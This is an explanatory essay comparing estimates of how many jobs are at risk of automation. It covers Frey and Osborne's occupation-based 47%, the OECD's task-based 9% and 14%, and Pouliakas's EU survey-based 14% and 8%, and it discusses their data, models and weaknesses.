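# Konstantinos Pouliakas on job-level and occupation-level estimates of automation risk

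## The dispute and Frey and Osborne's occupation-based estimate

Konstantinos Pouliakas is an economist at Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, who studies how exposed European jobs are to automation. In *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market* (2018), he used a survey of about 49,000 employees to estimate that about 14% of the EU's adult employees hold jobs at very high risk of automation. Cedefop puts that at roughly 31 million people. He argued that the risk depends on the tasks and skills of the individual job as well as on the occupation.

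The best-known earlier estimate, from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), is much larger than Pouliakas's and puts 47% of US employment at high risk. Two OECD working papers then used data on individual workers and found far lower figures: 9% in Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), and 14% in Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018). All four figures trace back to one set of expert judgements, which Frey and Osborne collected at a workshop in Oxford, so the gap between 47% and the rest does not come from different opinions about what machines can do.

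An occupation is a category of similar jobs in an official classification, such as "cashier". A job is the work that one person does for one employer, so the cashier in a village shop and the cashier in a furniture warehouse hold two jobs in one occupation. A task is a single activity within a job, such as issuing a receipt or advising a client, and the two cashiers may well do different tasks. Automation risk is the estimated probability that existing technology could do the work, not a forecast that anyone will lose the job. An occupation-based estimate like Frey and Osborne's gives both cashiers the same automation risk, while a job-level estimate like Pouliakas's gives each cashier a risk based on what their own job involves.

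### The question put to the experts

Frey studies technology and work at Oxford, where Osborne is a machine-learning researcher. In 2013 few employers had begun to use the new learning systems, so Frey and Osborne had no record of which occupations would be automated with these systems and asked machine-learning researchers instead.

Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, an online database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes about 900 occupations using surveys of workers and occupational experts. It lists the tasks particular to each occupation and scores all occupations on a common set of characteristics, such as manual dexterity or negotiation, so that even surgeons and dishwashers can be compared. The experts who judged whether occupations could be automated worked from the task lists, and Frey and Osborne later used the scores in their statistical model.

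At the workshop, Frey and Osborne and the researchers went through 70 occupations and asked whether the tasks of each could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 if they considered all of its tasks automatable, after allowing for ways an employer might simplify them, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Cashiers, taxi drivers and paralegals received a 1, while surgeons, nurses, clergy and waiters received a 0. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 occupations with a 1.

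Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, think some of these labels are plainly wrong. The group marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O\*NET's description of the occupation includes giving advice and its task list includes interviewing staff. Coelli and Borland also object to the condition about big data, because somebody has to gather the data. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations that the experts labelled automatable, 12 have average or above-average scores for "getting information". Frey and Osborne also did not report how they combined the experts' opinions into a single label.

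These objections are serious, but they are not reasons to prefer the lower figures to the higher one. The job-level studies reuse the same labels, and accountants are among the occupations that Pouliakas matched most often in his survey.

### The engineering bottlenecks

Economists had mostly assumed, following work by Autor, Levy and Murnane in 2003, that computers replace routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought that machine learning had removed this limit. Given enough data, a system could learn to drive or to draft legal documents without anyone writing down the rules. They adapted a standard production function to say so:

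Q = (L<sub>S</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> · L<sub>NS</sub><sup>β</sup>

Here Q is output, C is computer capital, L<sub>S</sub> is labour in tasks that computers can do, and L<sub>NS</sub> is labour in tasks that they cannot. The weight of L<sub>NS</sub> is β, a number between 0 and 1. Because C and L<sub>S</sub> are added together, a computer is a perfect substitute for a worker in tasks that computers can do. As computing gets cheaper, workers move into the other tasks. The estimate therefore depends on which tasks count as L<sub>NS</sub>. Frey and Osborne included those that run into one of three engineering bottlenecks, and they chose nine O\*NET variables to measure the bottlenecks.

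| Engineering bottleneck | O\*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

The first bottleneck arises because robots have trouble with irregular objects in cluttered places. A home is harder for them than a warehouse, where engineers can stick bar codes on the floor so that each robot can locate itself. Frey and Osborne argue that creative work is hard to automate mainly because nobody can state precisely what makes a novel thing valuable, and less because novelty is difficult to produce. Social tasks require reading emotion in real time and using common sense that people rarely put into words.

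Eight of the nine variables measure the level of an ability that the occupation requires. The ninth, cramped work space, measures how often the worker has to work in one. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is at the low end, packing oranges into crates at speed is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is at the top. Coelli and Borland count 246 such characteristics in O\*NET and note that Frey and Osborne gave no detailed reason for picking these nine. Complex problem-solving, for instance, could have represented creative intelligence just as well.

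The bottlenecks also reflect the technology of the early 2010s. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne accepted that chatbots could do many things that had once required human social intelligence. They still expected people to keep doing work that involves in-person relationships, radical originality or unstructured physical tasks unless AI made a major advance.

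### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

The next step was to find a rule connecting the nine scores to the expert labels. Write x for an occupation's nine scores and y for its label. The model first turns the scores into a single number f(x), a kind of automatability score, and then turns that number into a probability:

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−f(x)</sup>)

A score of zero gives a probability of one half. Large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0.

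Frey and Osborne compared three forms of f. The simplest, logistic regression, uses a weighted sum of the nine scores, so raising any one score always moves the probability in the same direction. The other two were Gaussian process classifiers. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over possible functions. It allows f to be nonlinear, so the effect of one variable can depend on the others. For example, originality might matter a good deal in occupations that need little dexterity and hardly at all in others.

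To choose between them, Frey and Osborne repeated the same test a hundred times, fitting each model to a random half of the 70 occupations and checking its output against the labels of the other half. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen occupation with label 1 above a randomly chosen one with label 0. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The better Gaussian process reached 0.894, the other 0.893 and logistic regression 0.827.

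An AUC of nearly 0.9 is a good result, but it measures agreement with the experts. None of the 70 labels records an occupation that machines had in fact taken over, so the test shows that the experts' judgements follow a pattern in the nine variables, but not whether they were right.

Frey and Osborne then applied the best model to all 702 occupations for which they had usable data, including the 70 that already had labels. The model's probability was 0.97 for cashiers and 0.89 for taxi drivers, both in line with the experts' labels. The experts had labelled waiters 0 after reading a list of their tasks, but the model's probability for them was 0.94. The model used only nine variables, and waiters' scores on these resemble those of occupations labelled 1.

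Frey and Osborne had allowed for such conflicts. They treated every label as a noisy measurement of an unknown truth, so that the pattern across all 70 could outweigh a single mistake. Later, in *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) argued that events had proved the model right about waiters, citing Eatsa, a restaurant chain that had opened without them. That conclusion seems premature. One chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, which is some evidence of technical potential, but the nine variables may equally have left out something that the experts noticed in the task list. The AUC can't settle the question either, because a high probability for waiters counts as an error in its calculation.

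Finally, Frey and Osborne weighted the occupations by employment. They sorted them into low risk (below 0.3), medium risk and high risk (above 0.7), and added up the number of Americans who worked in each group in 2010. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of employment, medium-risk occupations for 19% and low-risk occupations for 33%. The data covered 138 million jobs, so the famous 47% is about 65 million jobs.

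The distribution has two peaks, with most workers in occupations near 0 or 1 and few in between. Osborne and Frey attribute this to the confidence of a model that predicts most of the held-out labels correctly. The two peaks also make the headline share less sensitive to the exact cut-off. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 would raise the share from 47% to 66%.

### What the 70% threshold measures

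The 0.7 threshold applies to the model's estimated probability that an occupation is fully automatable. If an occupation is above the threshold, all its workers count towards the 47%, and if it is below, none of them do. The 47% therefore includes laundry and dry-cleaning workers, at 0.71, but not maids and housekeeping cleaners, at 0.69.

Later writers sometimes describe the threshold as a share of tasks. Pouliakas's literature review defines high-risk jobs as those in which at least 70% of the tasks are automatable, although his own results use a probability above 70%. These are very different measures. If machines could do only seven of an occupation's ten tasks, the Oxford experts would have had to label it 0, because their rule required all ten. The 0.97 for cashiers is the model's estimate of the probability that machines could take over the occupation entirely, not the share of a cashier's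 tasks that they could do.

Frey and Osborne also reject measuring risk by the share of tasks that machines could perform. In their 2023 reappraisal, they give the example of lamplighters, whose occupation would have looked safe by this measure because nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. The occupation disappeared anyway. Engineers usually automate work by reorganising it first.

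### Technical potential and job loss

Frey and Osborne asked what the technology could do, and wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Many readers nevertheless took the 47% as a forecast of mass unemployment. Frey and Osborne also listed reasons why adoption might lag behind what was technically possible. Where labour is cheap, a machine may cost more than it saves. Eighteenth-century cotton producers mechanised first in Britain, where wages were high relative to the price of capital. Regulators and public resistance may also hold a technology back. Arntz and colleagues add that workers can switch to other tasks when a machine arrives, and that new technology creates jobs as well as removing them.

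The 47% figure is not outlandish as an estimate of technical potential. Osborne and Frey observe that agriculture employed over 40% of the American workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2%. They think a 1900 estimate of how much existing work could be mechanised would probably have been similar.

Frey and Osborne are less convincing when they say that their study did not address pace. In the 2013 paper they leave the number of years unspecified, but they add "perhaps a decade or two" and suggest reading the probability scale as "a rough timeline" on which high-risk occupations go first. Coelli and Borland tested only whether the probabilities were related to changes in US employment by occupation between 2013 and 2018. Once they accounted for the older division between routine and non-routine work, the probabilities did not help explain those changes. Five years is a short period for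 such a test, and a technology can be capable long before employers adopt it, so the result is stronger evidence against the timeline than against the estimate of potential.

The job-level studies focus on a different weakness, which Frey and Osborne acknowledged in their own paper. Its probabilities do not capture within-occupation variation, meaning differences in tasks between jobs in the same occupation. In 2018 they judged that this variation "probably plays a minor role", since the work of a cashier or a taxi driver is essentially the same across companies and places. Where tasks differ, they expect employers to simplify them to use the new machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, and in the developed world nearly all of them ended up with the tractor.

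O\*NET has one set of scores for all cashiers, so it can't be used to test claims about how much cashiers' jobs differ. That requires asking individual cashiers about their work.

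## The OECD estimates of 9% and 14%

The OECD had already asked workers such questions in its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). Its interviewers test adults aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. They also ask those with jobs how often they do particular tasks, such as advising others, reading manuals or using their fingers for precision work. Workers in every country answer the same questions, so researchers can compare a sales worker in Korea with one in Austria, or two sales workers in the same town.

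Both OECD papers start from the premise that machines take over tasks, and that workers in the same occupation do different tasks. Arntz and colleagues cite two earlier findings in support. Autor and Handel (2013) found that tasks differ widely between workers in the same occupation. Spitz-Oener (2006) found that most of the adjustment to earlier computers came from changes in tasks within occupations rather than shifts in employment between them.

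A task that is hard to automate lowers the number of high-risk jobs whether all workers in an occupation do it or only some. If every salesperson has to persuade customers, an occupation-based estimate can account for the protection this gives them. If only some have to, the estimate will be wrong about part of the occupation. The OECD papers' explanation of the gap between their figures and 47% depends on this variation within occupations.

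### How Arntz and colleagues reached 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, three economists working at the ZEW research centre in Mannheim, took Frey and Osborne's probabilities as their starting point. They wanted to attach these to the Americans in PIAAC and see which tasks went with a high automation risk. But the data gave each worker's occupation only as a two-digit code in ISCO, the international classification of occupations, and a two-digit group is broad. Personal service workers, for example, include both waiters and hairdressers, and Frey and Osborne's model gave these probabilities of 0.94 and 0.11. Arntz and colleagues could not tell which probability belonged to which worker, so they gave each worker all the candidates for the group and let a statistical procedure weigh them:

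1. They entered each worker once for every candidate value, with equal weights adding up to one. They then fitted a regression that predicted automation risk from the worker's tasks and other characteristics.
2. The regression produced a single predicted risk for each worker. They compared this with the worker's candidates and gave more weight to the ones close to it.
3. They fitted the regression again with the new weights, and repeated the cycle until the weights settled.

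The weighting is meant to give a personal service worker who answers like a waiter a waiter's risk, but the published formula seems too weak to do this. It makes a candidate's weight proportional to e<sup>−d²/2</sup>, where d is the gap between the candidate and the prediction. If d is a difference between two probabilities, it can't exceed 1, so a perfect match gets at most about 1.65 times the weight of the worst possible one. Suppose the regression predicts 0.8 for a worker whose only candidates are 0.94 (waiter) and 0.11 (hairdresser). The new weights are then 56% and 44%, so the hairdresser's risk still gets nearly half the weight. This averaging pulls predictions towards the middle and away from the 70% threshold, whether or not waiters' jobs differ from one another.

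Arntz and colleagues converted answers about how often people did each task into rough shares of working time. Predicted risk was lower for people who spent more of their time influencing others, giving presentations, training colleagues or programming, and higher for those who spent more of it selling or exchanging information.

They then applied the fitted model to workers in 20 other countries, assuming that people with the same tasks and characteristics face the same risk everywhere. High-risk jobs made up 9% of jobs both in the United States and on average across all 21 countries. The share was lowest in Korea and Estonia, at 6%, and highest in Germany and Austria, at 12%. The two peaks in Frey and Osborne's distribution of risk had moved towards the middle, and the median American worker had a risk of 35%.

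Differences in the mix of occupations explained little of the variation between countries. When Arntz and colleagues reweighted Austrian workers to match the American mix, Austria's share of high-risk jobs stayed about three percentage points above that of the United States. They suggest that some countries organise work with less communication between people, and that others have already automated more. Countries that invest heavily in information technology do tend to have fewer high-risk jobs.

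As a check, they cite Dengler and Matthes (2015), who used a different method and put 15% of German jobs at risk. They also cite a survey in which 13% of German employees thought machines would probably replace their job. The first comparison is more useful, since employees know their own tasks but may know little about the technology.

### Bookkeepers and salespeople

Arntz and colleagues give two examples to explain why their figure is so much lower than 47%. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks at 98%, but only 24% of these clerks do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespersons the probability is 92%, but only 4% work without such interaction. The 24% and 4% figures come from the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, a separate American survey with detailed occupation codes.

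The bookkeeping figure shows variation within the occupation, because about a quarter of the clerks work without this interaction. The retail figure shows almost none, because 96% of salespeople deal with other people. Anyone reading a description of the occupation would know that this is part of the work.

It is also doubtful that contact with people makes a job hard to automate. The bottleneck was social intelligence, and a worker can meet many people without using much of it. Cashiers face customers all day, but the Oxford experts still labelled them automatable. A shop can let customers pay at a machine that has no social skills.

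The fitted model also gives little support to the examples. Arntz and colleagues list cooperation among the things that lower the risk, but its estimated effect is tiny and not clearly different from zero. More time spent selling or exchanging information raises the predicted risk. So contact with people can't by itself explain why most salespeople fell below the threshold.

The examples work better as an objection to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. If machines can't handle a salesperson's dealings with customers, then 92% was too high for the whole occupation. But Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to those same probabilities, so their procedure can't correct the mistake.

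### Sex, education and income as inputs

Osborne and Frey object that the Mannheim model is not really based on tasks, because it also includes the worker's sex, age, education and income. In such a model, an accountant's job becomes less automatable as the accountant's pay rises, and a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven one for decades. Osborne and Frey had also found that people in high-risk occupations tend to have less education and lower pay, but they treated this as a result, whereas Arntz and colleagues used education and pay as inputs.

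The objection matters much more for education than for sex. On the logistic scale usual for this type of regression, being a woman lowers the predicted risk by less than one percentage point. A worker with a predicted risk of 50% at the lowest of three education levels would have a risk of about 38% at the highest, even with exactly the same tasks.

PIAAC records how often an accountant gives advice, but not how difficult the advice is. Employers tend to pay more for harder work and to hire better-educated people to do it, so pay and education carry some information about tasks that the survey misses. Including them may well improve the prediction for the average worker, but not for people whose education has nothing to do with their job, such as a taxi driver with a PhD.

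The case for including the worker's own education is weaker than the case for including pay, because the model already has a separate variable for the education the job requires, and that variable has a large effect. It is hard to see why a driver's unused degree should make driving harder to automate.

Using education as an input also undermines one of the paper's main conclusions, that workers with little education face the greatest risk. In the United States, the model puts 44% of workers with only lower secondary education at high risk, and at most 1% of university graduates. Some of that gap probably reflects real differences in tasks, but the model would have produced a gap even between workers with identical tasks.

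### How Nedelkoska and Quintini reached 14%

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, used the original expert labels rather than the probabilities that Frey and Osborne had derived from them. They also avoided the coarse occupation codes and the demographic variables. Quintini (2019), an OECD economist, outlined the method in a conference presentation with the same title. They used the Canadian PIAAC data, which include four-digit occupation codes fine enough to identify the occupations that the experts had labelled. Canada also had the largest sample, and Temizel (2020), who repeats their method in a Delft master's thesis, *Who is at risk of automation?*, says they chose it for that reason.

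Nedelkoska and Quintini gave each Canadian worker in a labelled occupation that occupation's 1 or 0. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from how often the worker did tasks resembling the engineering bottlenecks, such as solving problems, teaching, advising, planning and influencing people. They could use the resulting weights to calculate an automation risk for every worker in 32 countries, including workers in occupations that the experts never discussed.

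| | Arntz and colleagues | Nedelkoska and Quintini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | The expert labels |
| Workers used to fit the model | United States | Canada |
| Occupation codes | Two-digit | Four-digit |
| Sex, education and income | Included | Left out |
| Countries covered | 21 | 32 |
| High-risk jobs | 9% | 14% |
| Lowest share | 6% (Korea, Estonia) | 6% (Norway) |
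| Highest share | 12% (Germany, Austria) | 33% (Slovakia) |

This is a cleaner design, but the labels still apply to whole occupations. Every Canadian cashier is labelled 1, meaning automatable, including any whose work a machine could not do. The regression therefore relies on differences between occupations, such as how much more often nurses give advice than cashiers do. Nedelkoska and Quintini then use it to estimate how risk differs among cashiers. This is reasonable if an extra hour of advising indicates the same difference in risk between two cashiers as between two occupations. The labels can't show whether it does, because the experts never judged two jobs in the same occupation.

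The 14% of jobs at high risk amount to more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Frey and Osborne's figure covered almost as many workers in the United States alone. A further 32% of jobs have a risk between 50% and 70%, and the median job has a risk of 48%. Nearly half of all jobs are above 50%, so the headline figure depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Osborne and Frey suggest that leaving out the demographic variables may explain why the 14% estimate is higher than the 9% one, but the table shows that much else changed at the same time.

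Temizel compared several countries' samples, chose the one that fitted best, and also estimated 14%. That estimate covers 33 countries, with 10% for the United States. The agreement suggests that the calculation is reproducible, but it adds little evidence about what machines can do because the thesis uses the same labels and survey.

The country results differ more between the two studies. Nedelkoska and Quintini put Norway at 6% and Slovakia at 33%, the lowest and highest figures in their range, but Arntz and colleagues had put them at 10% and 11%. The studies are closer than these figures make them look, because the median risk in the earlier one was already much higher in Slovakia (48%) than in Norway (34%), though few workers in either country were above 70%. A modest change in the model can move many workers across a fixed threshold.

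Quintini also compared each country with Canada to explain the differences in risk. About 70% of the difference came from workers in the same industry doing different tasks, and 30% from the mix of industries. When the comparison used occupations instead of industries, the split was equal. So a country can have many high-risk jobs both because many people work in automatable occupations and because people in the same occupation do more automatable work there. Some of the difference in tasks may come from the survey, since workers in different countries may mean different things when they say they often influence people.

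None of this shows how much the risk varies within a single occupation in a single country. Osborne and Frey asked the OECD to publish the risks by occupation. They noted that because only 14% of jobs were at high risk, two or three occupations might account for all of them.

### The bottlenecks that PIAAC measures poorly

Nedelkoska and Quintini wanted to use the same bottlenecks as the experts, but PIAAC was not designed to measure them. It covers social intelligence best, with questions on teaching, advising, persuading and negotiating, but none on assisting and caring for others. It has no questions on originality or the fine arts, so problem-solving is the nearest substitute for creative intelligence.

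Of the three bottlenecks, PIAAC measures perception and manipulation least well. It has no question about cramped or awkward workplaces, and its question about hands and fingers covers how often people use them, not how skilfully, so a surgeon and a packer can both answer "every day". This may be why, in the model of Arntz and colleagues, more time spent using fingers or hands is associated with a higher automation risk, although Frey and Osborne chose finger dexterity as a sign that work is hard to automate.

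Quintini warns that these gaps may lead to an overestimate "at low end". Many low-skilled jobs involve little teaching or negotiating. If anything protects them from automation, it is physical work in untidy places or caring for other people. Cleaning and food preparation are among the jobs at highest risk of automation in Temizel's results. But cleaners in private homes work in the kind of clutter that Frey and Osborne thought robots could not manage, and the PIAAC answers don't show whether someone works in a cluttered home or at a packer's bench.

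## Pouliakas's estimate from the skills that individual jobs require

Like the OECD authors, Pouliakas assumed that people in the same occupation do different work, and he reused the expert labels. But he described jobs differently, using a survey that asked employees which skills their jobs needed. He used the answers to estimate which jobs machines could take over and who holds them. The results also mattered for training policy, since they might show which skills go with safer jobs.

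The survey was the European Skills and Jobs Survey (ESJS), which Cedefop designed to find out how well employees' skills match their jobs. In spring 2014 the polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 48,676 employees aged 24 to 65 in all 28 countries then in the EU, most of them online. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how important skills such as planning, team-working and problem-solving were to their job. They also reported the level of literacy, numeracy and computer skills the job required, and how often it involved routine tasks or let them choose how to work.

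### Matching workers to the expert labels

To use the expert labels, Pouliakas had to find workers in the 70 occupations the experts had judged. The ESJS recorded everyone's occupation only in broad groups, a difficulty Arntz and colleagues had also faced. But 14,097 employees had also described their work in their own words. Telephone interviewers asked everyone for a description, while online respondents were asked for one only if they had trouble finding their occupation in a list.

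Linguists translated the descriptions into English, and Pouliakas searched them for keywords taken from official definitions of the occupations. For cashiers he used "cashier", "checkout assistant" and "checkout attendant", along with clues such as "cash register" and "ticket issuing". He required each match to fall in roughly the right broad occupational group. He also avoided ambiguous words such as "chief", which would have found more chief executives but also police chiefs.

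This gave him 3,471 workers, about 7% of the whole sample, in 68 of the labelled occupations. Each worker received the label of their occupation, so 1,899 had a 1 (automatable) and 1,572 had a 0. Accountants, cleaners, cashiers, waiters and nurses were among the most common matches.

Some of the keywords were looser than those for cashiers. The experts had labelled motorboat operators automatable, and Pouliakas's keywords for them include "boat builder". Unless the check on broad groups removed them, boat builders received a label meant for motorboat operators. Few workers can have been affected, but the keyword "cleaner" matters more. The experts had judged maids and housekeeping cleaners, and the keyword also matches people who clean offices and factories.

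### The model and its odds ratios

Pouliakas then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the matched workers' labels from their country and their answers about skills and tasks. The country term lets the general level of risk differ between countries, but the weights on skills and tasks are the same everywhere. Pouliakas used the model to calculate an automation risk for everyone in the sample, including the 93% of employees without a label.

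Each OECD paper fitted its model to workers in one country, the United States or Canada. Pouliakas pooled workers from 28 countries, so his weights depend less on how any one economy organises its work. He also used ratings of how important a skill is to a job, whereas PIAAC mostly measures how often people do a task. Importance ratings can capture skills that frequency measures can miss because they are essential but rarely used, such as a security guard's ability to calm a violent visitor. But people rate importance by their own standards, so a cashier and a surgeon may both give problem-solving a 9.

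Pouliakas reports the weights as odds ratios. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. An odds ratio is the number that multiplies the odds when a job has a certain characteristic, or one more unit of it, and everything else stays the same. A ratio above 1 means that the characteristic raises the automation risk, and a ratio below 1 means that it lowers the risk.

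| Characteristic of the job | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Needs advanced numeracy | 2.28 |
| Frequent routine tasks | 1.37 |
| Technical skills (per point of importance) | 1.08 |
| Customer-service skills (per unit) | 0.90 |
| Frequent autonomy | 0.77 |
| Generic skills (per unit) | 0.71 |
| Needs advanced literacy | 0.56 |
| Needs no computer skills | 0.56 |

"Generic skills" is a single scale that combines the ratings for communication, team-working, problem-solving, learning and planning.

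Suppose two accountants both start at even odds, a risk of 50%. The first often does routine tasks and needs advanced numeracy. Her odds become 1.37 × 2.28 = 3.12, a probability of 3.12 / 4.12, or 76%. The second often decides how to do his work, and his job needs one more unit of generic skills. His odds become 0.77 × 0.71 = 0.55, a probability of 35%. Only the first accountant is above the 70% threshold, although both have the experts' label of 1.

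Pouliakas expected the large effect of numeracy because he thought work that needs advanced mathematics would be easier to specify for a machine, even though such jobs are usually considered skilled. But the labels could explain the effect more simply. The many accountants among the matched workers need numeracy and are all labelled 1, while the cleaners and waiters rarely need it and are all labelled 0. A regression fitted to these workers will tend to find that numeracy raises the risk, whether or not it makes work easier to automate. The same pattern would explain why needing no computer skills almost halves the odds.

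If Coelli and Borland are right that the experts mislabelled accountants, part of the estimated numeracy effect comes from that error, and the model applies it to every other job that needs advanced numeracy.

Pouliakas also fitted a fuller model that keeps the ratings separate. In it, each extra point for planning or team-working lowers the odds by about 12%, so a difference of five points almost halves them. This fits the idea that social intelligence is hard to automate. The results for creative intelligence fit much less well. Of the two proxies Pouliakas used for it, problem-solving has no clear effect and learning slightly raises the risk. He suggests that jobs exposed to new technology may require more learning because workers have to keep up with it. That is plausible, but it means that the importance of learning is a poor measure of what machines can't do.

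### Who has a high-risk job

The median employee has an automation risk of 51%. The share of employees with a risk above 70% is 14% in the main model, which uses the combined scales, and 20% in the fuller model.

| Automation risk | Main model | Fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 14% | 20% |
| 50–70% | 40% | 35% |
| 30–50% | 34% | 32% |
| Below 30% | 12% | 14% |

Pouliakas tried several other versions, and the top group never exceeded about 21%. He combined the ratings because people who rate one skill highly tend to rate the others highly too, which makes separate weights hard to estimate. That correlation is a good reason to distrust the individual weights in the fuller model, but it doesn't make the model's predictions worse. He doesn't report testing which version better predicts the labels of held-out workers, so "14% to 21%" would be a fairer summary of his results than 14%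 alone.

Cedefop describes the jobs between 50% and 70% as facing "transformation", and those between 30% and 50% as facing "some adjustment". The model does not support these descriptions, because a probability of 60% does not measure how many of a job's tasks will change.

Pouliakas estimates that machine operators, craft workers and people in elementary jobs face a higher risk of automation than managers and professionals. He also estimates lower risks in education, health care, social services and culture.

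Men have 39% higher odds of being in a high-risk job than comparable women. Pouliakas explains this partly by the technical and numerical skills that men's jobs more often require. Nedelkoska and Quintini found instead that women face the higher risk. Since Pouliakas's result depends partly on the numeracy weight, it may also depend on how the experts labelled accountants.

He concludes that workers with less education are more at risk, but the difference is small. Among otherwise similar employees, the average risk is only about two percentage points lower at the highest level of education than at the lowest, and the odds of having a risk above 70% do not clearly differ. Arntz and colleagues had found a far larger gap using a model that included education as an input, which Pouliakas left out of his. The surveys and countries differ, but his result strengthens the suspicion that their model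 produced much of the gap.

Employees who had received no training in the previous year had 28% higher odds of being in a high-risk job. Pouliakas finds this striking because they may need new skills the most. Employers may offer less training for routine work, so it doesn't follow that training would make these employees' jobs safer.

High-risk jobs also pay slightly less per hour. Pouliakas puts the difference at about 3.5%, a figure Cedefop repeats, but his table of results implies about 3% for workers of the same age, sex, education and length of service. The difference falls to about 2% once he also accounts for occupation, industry and other features of the job. People in high-risk jobs were less satisfied with them, but rated their chance of losing their job within a year only 0.1 points higher than other employees did, on a scale from 0 to 10.

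### The reduction from 14% to 8%

Pouliakas then argues that a job is in serious danger only if machines could do it and the employer is unwilling to invest in its staff. He therefore removed the high-risk employees whose employers paid the full cost of their training, which cut the share from 14% to 8.3%. Also removing those whose employers paid part of the cost lowered it to 7.6%. Cedefop presents the result as a "final estimate" of about 8%, or 18 million workers.

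The idea behind this step is reasonable. Pouliakas points out that replacing staff quickly can reduce a firm's creativity and drive, and a firm that pays for training may be more inclined to keep its staff and move them to other work.

Paying for training is weak evidence of what an employer will do when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The training may have nothing to do with automation, as with a fire safety course, or it may teach employees to use the machine that will later replace some of them. A firm can also automate a cashier's job and keep the cashier employed by retraining them as a buyer. And some firms that don't pay for training don't have the money for machines either.

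Pouliakas had no data on which employers later automated, so he could not test the assumption. He also made just one adjustment for employers' behaviour, and it could only lower the figure. The 14% estimates technical potential, so readers can compare it with the 9%, 14% and 47% in the other studies. The 8% is not comparable with those figures because it also includes a guess about employers.

### Weaknesses in the survey data

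Pouliakas found that the employees who described their work were more likely than the rest to be women, older and less educated, and less likely to work in clerical or sales jobs. This matters if the link between skills and automation differs between them and other employees, because he estimated that link only from those who gave a description.

The ESJS also measures some bottlenecks badly. It has no question about cramped workplaces or dexterity. Pouliakas used "technical skills" as a substitute for dexterity, but that question covers specialist and product knowledge as well as operating equipment. He used customer-handling skills for "assisting and caring for others", but these include selling, so a nurse and a car dealer could both give them a 10.

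The model uses the same skill weights in every country, which Pouliakas acknowledges is a generous assumption given how much their economies differ. A separate term for each country lets the general level of risk vary, but it also makes the estimates depend on which workers happened to be matched. In a logistic regression with such terms, the average predicted risk of a country's matched workers always equals the share of them with a 1. There were only about 120 matched workers per country. If those in one country included many accountants and few nurses, the model would raise the predicted risk of everyone else there.

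The national figures suggest that this had a large effect. The median risk was 68% in Bulgaria, 36% in Germany and 18% in Finland. Pouliakas calls Finland an outlier and puts little weight on the national results because the samples were small. But the same predictions make up the European total, and half of Bulgarian employees had a risk above 68%, which is close to the threshold or over it.

Country and a few personal characteristics together account for 49% of the variation in predicted risk across Europe. Adding occupation, industry and other features of the job raises this only to 52%. The personal characteristics shift the risk by three percentage points at most, so almost all of the 49% must come from the country, which is a large share for an estimate meant to capture the skills of individual jobs.

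### Job advertisements and artificial intelligence

Pouliakas (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and job automation*, repeated several criticisms of the method he had used three years earlier. The method extends the experts' subjective views on a few occupations to all workers, and it treats the tasks of a job as fixed, although new technology often changes them. He also thought that surveys described tasks and occupations too broadly.

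He instead used online job advertisements from July 2018 to July 2020, collected in Cedefop's Skills-OVATE database. For each of 379 detailed occupations, he recorded whether employers mentioned each of 39 work activities, such as inspecting equipment or coaching others. He then identified the activities associated with high automation risk, using a form of regression that drops activities that add little to the prediction.

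Occupations whose advertisements mentioned communicating with people outside the organisation had a risk 19 percentage points lower, other activities being equal. Coaching others lowered it by 18 points and creative thinking by 11, while inspecting equipment raised it by 11.

The new data did not lead to a new estimate of the share of jobs at risk. In their conference abstract, *Automation risk in the EU labour market*, Branka, Pouliakas and Kvetan planned to calculate the risks afresh from the expert labels. In the final paper, Pouliakas used Frey and Osborne's probabilities instead, partly because he could not match 18 of the 70 labelled occupations to the advertisements. He therefore gained detail about activities but returned to one risk per occupation, so the results can't show whether one cashier's job is safer than another's.

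Advertisements are also biased, because employers leave out skills they take for granted and fill many jobs without advertising online. In this study, "assisting and caring for others" raised the automation risk, the opposite of what the bottlenecks imply. Pouliakas thinks this is because hospitals and care providers often recruit nurses and carers through other channels, so most of the advertisements in this category are about helping customers.

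Using the activities in advertisements, his best models correctly classified occupations as above or below the 70% threshold in about 70% of cases. Using O\*NET's descriptions instead raised this to 77–78%, partly because Frey and Osborne had calculated their probabilities from O\*NET scores. Neither figure measures how well the models predicted which occupations employers automated.

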